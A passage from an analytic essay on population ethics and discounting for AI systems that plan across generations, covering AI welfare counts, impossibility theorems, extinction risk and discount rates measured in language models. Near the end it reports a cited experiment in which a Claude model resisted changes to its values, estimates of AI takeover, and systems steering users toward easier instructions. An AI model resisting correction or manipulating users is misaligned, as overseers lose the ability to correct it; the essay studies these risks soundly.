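| 284 billion | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 2% |

With only a few billion agents, a loss of 0.2 per human would not be justified even if AI welfare counted fully. But a rule for many generations also has to work after 2050, and the number of agents might grow faster. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040 and is based on machine learning. The median estimate was that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and of a trillion within ten, though some respondents expected this to take centuries or never happen. Welfare capacity is only the potential to be benefited or harmed, so these estimates don't imply that the agents would live well.

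The average view protects humans from being outnumbered, but it has disturbing consequences. Suppose a system must add either a trillion agents with welfare of 0.1 or five billion agents in torment, with welfare of −1. Average welfare would be about 0.11 with the first option and 0.13 with the second, so the average view favours adding the agents in torment.

The average view also makes it unclear how to count agents in proportion to their probability of having welfare. Suppose the trillion agents have a 2 percent chance of having welfare, and humans lose nothing. If each agent counts as a fiftieth of an individual, the average is 9 billion divided by 30 billion, or 0.30. If we instead calculate the average with and without the agents and weight the two results by their probabilities, we get 0.69. On the total view, both methods give 9 billion.

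### Inequality and population size in one formula

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what a very powerful AI system would do if it maximised human welfare. They give it a general objective with two adjustable parameters, μ and ν:

∫₀^∞ N^ν e^(−ρt) u((Σ cᵢ^μ)^(1/μ)) M dt

N is the number of people, cᵢ is the consumption of person i, ρ is the discount rate, and M is the probability that humanity has survived until time t. The parameter μ is at most 1, and lower values give more weight to people who consume little. The parameter ν runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much population size matters.

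| Case | μ | ν | What a powerful system might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | 1 | 1 | Create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living |
| Millian | 1 | 0 | Keep the population small, by birth control or even killing |
| Rawlsian | Towards −∞ | 0 | Redistribute until everyone consumes the same |

The formula doesn't quite match these names. If μ is 1, the inner bracket is total consumption, so adding people who consume something raises the value even when ν is 0. Replacing the sum with an average fixes this.

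Growiec and Prettner apply the formula only to humans, but the corrected version can also cover AI agents. Its value is N^ν times average welfare if u is linear, μ is 1, welfare levels replace consumption, and there is only one period. The table gives N in billions and omits the loss to humans.

| ν | 10 billion humans at 0.7 | With a trillion AI agents at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
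| 0.5 | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 107.00 |

The expansion becomes an improvement once ν exceeds about 0.41. Stronger inequality aversion hardly helps the humans, because 99 percent of the population already has a welfare level of 0.1. Even if only the worst-off count, the threshold rises to just 0.42. A concern for equality would also lead the system to take from humans and give to AI agents, who are worse off.

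Choosing a small positive ν only raises the size a population must reach before its numbers outweigh its lower welfare. With ν at 0.5, a population of just over 49 trillion at a welfare level of 0.01 ranks above 10 billion at 0.7. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population with very good lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) illustrates that ranking by the average avoids this conclusion.

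Another approach is to limit how much newcomers can add. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes valuing newcomers by their connection to an existing community and discounting whatever they duplicate. In its model, M barely happy strangers add a fraction M/(N + M) of a maximum value to a community of N members. With 10 billion humans, the first 10 billion newcomers would add half the maximum, the first trillion would add 99 percent, and a second trillion would add only another half a percent.

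This limit stops sheer numbers from dominating the total, but it makes a newcomer's value depend on how many others arrived first. If the same limit applied to suffering, the pain of the second trillion beings would hardly matter. Favouring an existing community also resembles the partiality towards earlier generations that Ramsey rejected.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations avoids all such problems. Unlike the anonymity theorems for fixed, endless sequences, these results need only finite populations. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents two of them. By the first, anyone with a complete and transitive ranking must accept at least one of these conclusions:

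| Conclusion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Repugnant | For any population of very happy people, a much larger one with lives barely worth living is better |
| Sadistic | Adding a small number of horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with positive welfare |
| Very anti-egalitarian | For any population with equal welfare, a less equal one of the same size is better, despite a lower total and average |
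| Anti-dominance | One population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier |
| Anti-addition | Adding a group can be bad even though adding a larger and worse-off group would be better |
| Extreme priority | No number of excellent new lives can justify lowering one person from just above zero to just below it |

The second theorem has a shorter proof. It shows that four conditions, each attractive by itself, can't all hold:

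- Quality: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group and any two lower welfare levels, there is some larger group at the lowest level such that moving everyone in both groups to the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
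- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make things worse.

Suppose that 10 billion humans at 0.7 are the population that the quality condition requires, and that a trillion AI agents form a large enough group for inequality aversion. Then:

1. Raise the humans to 0.8 and add a trillion AI agents at 0.01. By dominance addition, this is no worse than the original population.
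2. Put all humans and AI agents at 0.02 instead. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the outcome of step 1.
3. Raise everyone from 0.02 to 0.03. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.
4. By the quality condition, the original 10 billion at 0.7 are at least as good as everyone at 0.03.

The original population would therefore be better than itself. If a trillion agents weren't enough for step 2, a larger number would be, and the other steps would still work. The total view avoids this contradiction because it violates the quality condition, and the average view avoids it because it violates dominance addition. Treating AI agents as tools would remove them from the example, but the theorem would still apply because the trillion newcomers could be human.

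### Eckersley's proposal for uncertain objectives

Eckersley argues that an AI system couldn't avoid the problem by learning its values from people, because the conflict would reappear in its supervisors' answers. If they accept all four conditions when comparing populations two at a time, their answers form a cycle, so no complete ranking fits them. Combining total and average welfare with fixed weights doesn't help either, because the average stops making any practical difference once technology allows a much larger population.

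Eckersley therefore proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, but at least two of the four comparisons must stay open. If the system leaves only step 4 open, the first three steps still imply that a population with everyone at 0.03 is better than the original one, so the system violates the quality condition rather than leaving it undecided.

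In the other version, the system assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a 25 percent or higher probability of being violated. In general, for a cycle with n steps, that probability is at least 1/n for at least one condition.

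Eckersley acknowledges that the main difficulty is deciding what to do when the objective doesn't determine a choice. The system could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the uncertain options as equal or investigate further. None of these is ideal. Doing nothing may let a population grow or shrink by default, and asking for supervision leaves the decision to people alive today.

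When some pairs are unranked, a series of harmless-looking choices can also lead to an outcome that nobody would choose directly. Suppose the system leaves steps 1 and 4 open and settles open questions at random. It might take step 1 in one decade and steps 2 and 3 in later ones, bringing everyone down to 0.03 without choosing an outcome it ranked lower than the one before. Remembering the starting point wouldn't help, because the system doesn't rank the first population against the last.

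Using probabilities, an agent can follow more flexible rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin and asking for supervision otherwise. But someone has to choose the probabilities and the margin. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others, but gives no proof.

### How long a generation lasts

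The rules for welfare streams assign a welfare level to each generation but don't specify how long a generation lasts. Human generations last about 25 years, while developers may replace an AI model within months. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, welfare a century from now has a weight of 0.96 if generations last 25 years, because only four have passed. If generations last six months, 200 have passed and the weight is 0.13.

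Stating the discount rate per year and converting it keeps discounting from depending on the length of a generation. A factor of 0.99 per 25 years corresponds to about 0.9998 per half-year. Other rules are also sensitive to the length of a generation. Under rank-discounted utilitarianism with γ at 0.9, the hundred worst-off generations have nearly all the weight. They cover 2,500 years if each lasts 25 years, but only 50 years if each lasts six months.

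If a human generation lasts 25 years and an AI generation six months, a century contains four human generations and 200 AI generations. Weighting every generation equally would then give AI agents 98 percent of the total weight, regardless of how many individuals there were. Using the same calendar periods for everyone avoids this, but it groups successive AI models into the same 25-year period.

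Even calendar time may be the wrong measure, because a digital mind might fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours, as Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note. An agent that ran a thousand times faster than a human would live through 80 years of experience in about 29 days. If welfare depends on experienced time, that agent has a thousand times as much welfare per calendar year as a human with the same level of welfare at each moment. If it depends on calendar time, as one consideration in Caviola and Saad's survey allows, the extra speed adds no welfare.

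### Copies and successive versions

Counting AI agents is difficult because software isn't tied to one body. Shiller points out that people can transfer, clone or fork a system, and that the same hardware can run several models. One model on one group of processors might serve a hundred people as a virtual friend. Shiller counts a hundred individuals in this case, one for each relationship, but we could also count the model as a single individual.

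The choice of what to count as one subject can matter more than the probability that AI agents have welfare. Suppose the trillion agents are copies of a thousand models. If each copy is a separate subject at 0.1, they add 100 billion to total welfare. If each model is one subject at 0.1, they add only 100, which can't justify a human loss of 2 billion. But a single subject spread across many machines might have much more welfare than a human. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents suggested that a data centre's whole "hivemind" might have one important experience.

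Two copies of an AI agent may start out identical, then diverge as they talk to different people and form different memories. Discounting duplicates, as *Eigenism* does, would give the second copy little value at first and more as it became different. This may be reasonable if the value lies in what is distinctive about each mind. It is less convincing for suffering, since one copy's pain seems just as bad when another copy feels the same pain.

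Shiller also offers a way to weight agents by activity and by how many mind-like traits they show. Each of five traits gets a score from 1 to 3, and the total is squared and then divided by its maximum, 225. Virtual friends score 14 out of 15, which gives 0.87, but Shiller expects each to run for only about six hours a week, so counting by active hours would give them much less weight than a headcount does. The traits concern how a system appears, so the score doesn't measure its welfare.

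Successive versions of an AI system could also count as either one continuing subject or many separate ones. Suppose a developer replaces a system every six months for 25 years, and the system always has a welfare level of 0.1. If lifetime welfare is this level multiplied by the number of years lived, one continuing subject has a life worth 2.5, while fifty separate subjects have lives worth 0.05 each. The total is the same, but a rule that gives priority to the worst-off lives would give much more priority to helping the fifty short-lived versions.

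Whether the versions are one subject also matters for compensation. A benefit to a later version can make up for a loss to an earlier one only if both are the same subject, as when people save for their own old age. Stable goals and personality, two of Shiller's traits, give some reason to treat an updated system as the same individual, but developers can change both in an update.

### Comparing human and AI welfare

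The figure of 0.1 for AI agents assumes that their welfare and ours fit on the same scale. Caviola and Saad's survey includes several reasons to doubt this. Human capacity for welfare depends on the limits of human happiness and suffering, which we don't know well, and the capacities of humans and AI agents may not be comparable at all. Training rewards don't provide a scale either. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so a larger reward doesn't show that the agent benefits more.

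The aggregation rule determines how welfare must be compared between humans and AI agents. Adding up welfare in a fixed population requires that a gain of 0.1 represent the same change in welfare for both, but the two scales can have different zeros. Comparing totals for populations of different sizes also requires a common zero. Leximin requires only judgments about who is worse off. Strong Pareto requires no comparison between individuals, but it can't be used to rank two outcomes when moving from one to the other benefits AI agents and harms humans.

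Taking expected values over possible scales doesn't solve the problem, because a planner's decision would depend on which unit it held fixed. Suppose a unit of AI welfare is equally likely to be worth a tenth of a human unit or ten human units. Its expected value is 5.05 human units. But a human unit is then equally likely to be worth ten AI units or a tenth of one, so its expected value is 5.05 AI units, and each kind of welfare appears to be worth about five times the other.

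## Where the positions disagree: the end of the sequence, consistency and completeness

Planners who agree on whose welfare counts and how to measure it may still disagree about whether the sequence of generations ends, whether one generation may bind the next, and whether a system needs a complete ranking. Some of these disputes are about facts and others are about ethics or rationality, so they would have to be settled in different ways.

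### If humanity may die out

The theorems against equal weight assume an endless sequence. Suppose instead that humanity faces the same probability h of extinction after every generation, and that a planner gives equal weight to every generation that actually lives. The first generation exists for certain, the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The expected total is therefore

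u(x₁) + (1 − h)u(x₂) + (1 − h)²u(x₃) + …

This is a discounted sum with a discount factor of 1 − h. If u is 1 for every generation, the sum equals the expected number of generations, 1/h. That is 1,000 generations if h is 0.1 percent and 500 if h is 0.2 percent.

Ramsey's objection to discounting doesn't rule out this sum, but the sum still violates finite anonymity, because it is larger when a high welfare level goes to the generation more likely to exist. Stern also uses extinction risk to justify his discount rate of 0.1 percent a year.

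Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out which risks belong in the discount factor. A selfish person discounts for both the risk of extinction and the risk of their own death. In a whole population, births can make up for individual deaths. If the population stays constant, only the risk of extinction remains, and the factor is again 1 − h. By the same reasoning, if a developer replaces AI agents every few months with successors that have equal welfare, the replacement gives no reason to discount.

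If the population grows at rate n and the planner adds up everyone's welfare, the factor becomes (1 − h)(1 + n). With h at 0.1 percent and n at 0.2 percent, it exceeds 1, so the sum is infinite. Growiec and Prettner expect other reasons for discounting to keep the sum finite in practice, but a planner who rejects those reasons can't rely on them. If AI agents count and their numbers keep growing faster than h, extinction risk alone doesn't keep the total finite.

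### A risk that the system can change

The factor 1 − h treats the risk as fixed, but a powerful AI system could raise or lower it. Suppose that h is 0.2 percent and every generation has welfare 1. Permanently halving the risk doubles the expected total from 500 to 1,000. If a designer sets γ at 0.998 to represent extinction and the system's model of the world omits that risk, halving the risk doesn't change the system's score. If the model includes the risk, the system counts it twice, and halving it raises the score only from 250 to 334. A designer who wants a system to value survival should therefore put extinction in the model of the world and leave it out of γ.

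Growiec and Prettner argue that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. This is right for a one-off threat. Removing a 1 percent chance of extinction adds 10 expected generations if the later risk is 0.1 percent per generation, but only one if it is 1 percent. Halving the risk in every later generation, however, doubles the expected number of generations at either level. Growiec and Prettner allow for this exception, which may matter more for a system with lasting influence.

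In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner discuss a formula in which the risk depends on consumption C and on spending for safety H:

h = a · C^ε · H^(−β)

where a, ε and β are positive constants. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell found that a society that recognises the growing risk will spend more on safety as it gets richer, so the risk first rises and then falls. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI system might have its values locked in before anyone learns that consumption raises the risk. It might then spend nothing on safety, and extinction would become certain in the long run.

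### A risk that may fade away

If the risk falls towards zero fast enough, the sequence may never end. Suppose the risk is 10 percent after the first generation and halves with each generation after that. The probability that humanity survives forever is then about 81 percent, and the expected number of generations is infinite. That number remains infinite even if the planner gives this scenario a probability of one in a thousand.

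The expected number of generations can be infinite even when eventual extinction is certain. If the risk of extinction is 1/2 after the first generation, 1/3 after the second, 1/4 after the third and so on, generation t exists with probability 1/t. The expected number of generations is the sum of these probabilities, which grows without limit even though the probabilities fall to zero.

An infinite expected total is of little use for making decisions because it can't rank a plan with an even chance of an endless good future above a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of one. A planner could compare running totals of expected welfare, which do rank these two plans, but that method leaves other pairs unranked. The theorems on endless sequences therefore apply again, except when a choice's effects stop after finitely many generations, because the expected difference in welfare is then finite.

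Uncertainty about a constant risk causes a milder problem. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The 100th generation after this one exists with probability 0.68 and the 1,000th with probability 0.45. A constant discount factor that gave 0.68 for the 100th generation would give only 0.02 for the 1,000th. The appropriate discount rate falls over time, because humanity is more likely to last 1,000 generations if the risk is low.

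### How large the risk is

Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The last two columns of the table show the annual risk if each probability is spread evenly over 75 years, and the expected number of years until catastrophe if that risk continued forever.

| Estimate from | Probability by 2100 | Risk per year | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Below 0.00013% | Over 750,000 |
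| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 0.38% | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 5% | 0.07% | 1,500 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 17% | 0.24% | 410 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | 0.92% | 110 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Over 95% | Over 3.9% | Under 26 |

The figures from Metaculus and Ord cover all causes, and AI accounts for more than half of each. The other figures cover only AI and come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Some of the figures include permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. Metaculus forecasters have an incentive to give low estimates, because they can't collect points after an extinction.

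Spreading the risk evenly over time may also be a mistake. If most of the danger comes from a single event, such as the arrival of very powerful AI, the risk could fall sharply once humanity has survived it. Someone may therefore assign a high probability both to extinction this century and to a very long future.

The choice of estimate for extinction risk can decide a policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers whether pausing science would be worthwhile if new technology could cause extinction. In one version of its model, a pause is worthwhile at discount rates up to about 0.47 percent a year using domain experts' estimates of the risk, but only below about 0.05 percent using superforecasters' lower estimates.

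Better estimates of extinction risk would narrow the range of reasonable discount factors, though there are no past frequencies of extinction to learn from. But they couldn't rule out an infinite expected total, because the planner would have to be certain that the risk never fades in the ways described above and that the population never outgrows it. Evidence can make both possibilities unlikely, but it can hardly reduce their probability to zero.

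### Must a plan made now bind later generations?

A planner who uses Chichilnisky's rule or rank discounting, or who aggregates parties with different discount factors, must either hold later planners to the first plan or let them apply the rule again.

The best argument for commitment is that some plans are worth starting only if later generations finish them. If one generation leaves a forest standing and the next cuts it down, the first generation's sacrifice benefits only the second. The plan reversal under Chichilnisky's rule leaves everyone from the 51st period onwards with nothing, although no planner has learned anything new.

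The best argument for freedom is that the first planners will be wrong about something. Growiec and Prettner point out that people's understanding of their own needs and values has changed repeatedly with scientific and social progress, and will almost certainly change again. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of making a discovery that turns a plan into a mistake, this will more likely than not happen within 69 generations. The first generation also has no obvious authority over people who never agreed to its plan.

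These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A time-consistent planner may not abandon a plan merely because time has passed, but the plan can include instructions for different discoveries, such as "leave the forest standing unless a disease infects the trees". Such a plan could in principle cover most of what later generations learn about the world. The arguments conflict mainly over changes that the first planners couldn't foresee or wouldn't have accepted, above all changes in values.

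Restricting later generations can also protect the freedom of those who come after them. A ban on felling more trees than will grow back limits the third generation's freedom, but it leaves the fifth generation a forest to make decisions about. Someone who values the freedom of later people in general therefore has a reason to restrict some of them, at least from acting irreversibly. This doesn't justify requiring them to use what they inherit in a particular way.

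With AI systems, the more immediate danger may be too much commitment. Growiec and Prettner argue that a powerful system will by default resist any change to its values, because a changed system would no longer pursue them. They cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude showed such resistance. They therefore want a system to be corrigible, meaning it corrects its goals in light of new information without drifting towards harmful ones.

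They illustrate the risk with four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals which start out right cannot be corrected later. If each is 50 percent, the probability of extinction or permanent loss of control is about 19 percent. A third of that probability comes from cases where the AI's goals were right at first. The inputs are invented, so the result shows only that good initial values may not be enough to prevent these outcomes.

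A later planner who simply wants more for the present can usually cite some new fact as a reason to change the plan. Historical discounting lets the influence of earlier preferences fade, whatever the reason for the change. Another approach is to let later generations revise a plan only after a delay or with broad agreement. To choose among such arrangements, it would help to know how often long-lasting constitutions and trusts have prevented bad decisions and how often they have preserved them. That evidence wouldn't show whether the first generation has a right to bind people who reject its values.

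### Must a system rank every pair of options?

The sum preorder, the catching-up criterion and one of Eckersley's proposals for AI systems leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Critics object that others could exploit a system with gaps in its ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this objection to a money-pump argument by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. Three streams from the discussion of the sum preorder can show how it works:

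x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …)

y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …)

z = (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …)

The sum preorder ranks x above z but doesn't rank y against either. Suppose an AI manager has a plan that produces x. Someone offers it y instead, and it accepts because y isn't worse than x. Then someone offers it z, and it accepts because z isn't worse than y. After these two trades, the first generation has lost everything and nobody has gained.

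The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option that it ranks below one it turned down earlier. The manager gave up x for y, so it must refuse z. Sami Petersen, also a philosopher, has developed this reply into a formal rule for choosing over time and argues that it protects agents with incomplete rankings from all money pumps. Such an agent can choose in three steps:

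1. Discard any option that ranks below another available option.
2. Discard any option that ranks below one the agent has already turned down.
3. Choose any of the remaining options.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational agent considers only the choices ahead, not the options it has turned down. The second step violates this assumption. The dispute about completeness therefore partly repeats the one about commitment, since in both an agent can keep its later choices consistent with its earlier ones by taking the past into account. In a series of AI systems, each would need a record of the options its predecessors rejected. Otherwise, a developer could cause the loss in the example just by replacing the manager between the two trades.

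The rule also protects only against outcomes that rank below something the agent gave up, so it doesn't prevent the gradual decline in the population example.

The money-pump argument alone would not show that a system needs a single number for each option. The lexicographic order ranks every pair of options, so an agent that follows it never trades for something worse, yet no real-valued function represents the order. Gustafsson needs further arguments for the other conditions of expected utility theory, and those arguments rely on completeness.

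Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that some decision theorists require only that it be possible to extend the ranking to a complete one without contradiction. The sum preorder meets this requirement, because Szpilrajn's lemma guarantees a complete extension. But no complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and permutation invariance, so the extension would have to treat some generations differently because of their dates. A planner who left the ranking incomplete on principle has no reason to complete it that way.

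Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see advantages in leaving gaps in a system's preferences. A system that fills them may steer people towards outcomes about which they have no settled view. And a system that adds up its scores under different instructions has an incentive to persuade its users to give easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest preferences that are complete only locally. For any fixed schedule of instructions, the system would rank everything it could do, but it wouldn't rank outcomes across different schedules, so it would have no reason to prefer one schedule to another.

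Applied to generations, this would remove an AI manager's incentive to raise people who ask for little, but it could also make the manager neglect humanity's survival. If humanity dies out, nobody gives instructions any more, so survival and extinction involve different schedules and the system leaves them unranked. Someone would have to add a separate duty to keep humanity alive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems.

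Experiments could show whether an AI system can follow Petersen's rule reliably over thousands of choices, and how often its rankings leave important decisions open. They won't answer the philosophical question of whether rationality requires an agent to ignore the options it has rejected.

### Rates that people endorse

People are very impatient in experiments where they choose between money now and money later. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis that found a mean discount rate of about 33 percent a year, compared with about 5 percent in typical models of whole economies.

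Experts recommend much lower rates for public decisions. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 economists for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median rate for risk-free public projects was 2 percent, which more than three-quarters of the economists found acceptable. The median discount rate on welfare alone was 0.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero. The same four researchers later surveyed philosophers for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

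Economists who agree on a discount rate for goods can still disagree about ethics. Under the formula ρ + θg, with growth at 2 percent, an economist who sets ρ at zero and θ at 1 gets a rate of 2 percent. An economist who sets ρ at 1 percent and θ at 0.5 gets the same rate, but gives less weight to later people's welfare and is less concerned about inequality.

Official discount rates vary as well. The US Office of Management and Budget has recommended about 7 percent, based on the pre-tax return on private investment. The British Treasury's 2018 guidance starts at 3.5 percent and falls in steps to 1 percent after 300 years. The initial 3.5 percent includes 2 points for economic growth, 0.5 for impatience, and 1 for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out a project's returns.

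### Rates that language models express

*EconEvals* (2025) put similar questions to 16 large language models, asking them to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the trials. The interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8 percent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the models were fairly consistent, and in a follow-up test with six of them, changing the user's name made almost no difference.

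In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured models' impatience with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between sums of money. Impatience is expressed as a parameter k, where a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value, so a higher k means more impatience. The models' values were between an eighth and a third of the human value of about 0.013. But an agent with values in that range would still demand roughly 60 to 160 percent more money to wait a year, far more than any model in *EconEvals*. Differences between the models and between the questionnaires may both contribute to the gap.

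Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on investment choices with a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 after six months and a larger sum after ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the six-month option met the deadline. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on which option was listed first. Only models from leading companies chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

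In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones didn't fit consistent discounting at all. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared $1,000 now with larger sums up to 60 months later, and left models without consistent discount curves out of its main analysis. GPT-4o's choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. A system that reapplied such a curve each day could reverse its plans, as the work-and-play agent did.

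A related experiment shows how much a question's wording can affect a model's answer. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay, and varied the user's country. Under two wordings, Mistral Large 3's averages by continent ranged from about $9 to $18. Under a third, it gave $25, the highest amount on offer, for all 193 countries. This measures the price of waiting rather than a discount rate, but answers to questions about discounting could be just as sensitive to wording.

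The table compares the main rates.

| Source of the rate | What it discounts | Rate per year | Value today of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in experiments | Mostly money | 33% | Almost nothing |
| US guidance | Goods | 7% | 0.1 |
| British guidance | Goods | 3.5%, falling | 5 |
| Median economist | Goods | 2% | 14 |
| Median economist | Welfare | 0.5% | 61 |
| Models in *EconEvals* | Money | 3.8% to 11.4% | Between 2 and almost nothing |

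### Why these rates don't settle the question

Most of the rates concern money or goods. A user who can earn 5 percent in a savings account should take $100 now over $103 in a year, however much they care about later generations. A model that chooses well for this user will therefore show a positive interest rate, but that rate does not measure how the model would weigh welfare. None of these experiments had a model choose between the welfare of different generations.

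The models' answers may also repeat human ones. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a model's statement that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate common in experiments on people. A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, but this one is plausible for a system trained on human writing. If it is right, agreement between models and people does not independently support any discount rate.

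The economists' answers about welfare address the ethical question most directly. The respondents presumably had reasons for their answers, but a survey doesn't test those reasons. Part of any answer may reflect a guess about extinction risk that better evidence would change. Surveys also reach only people alive now, and a higher discount rate favors them over people not yet born.
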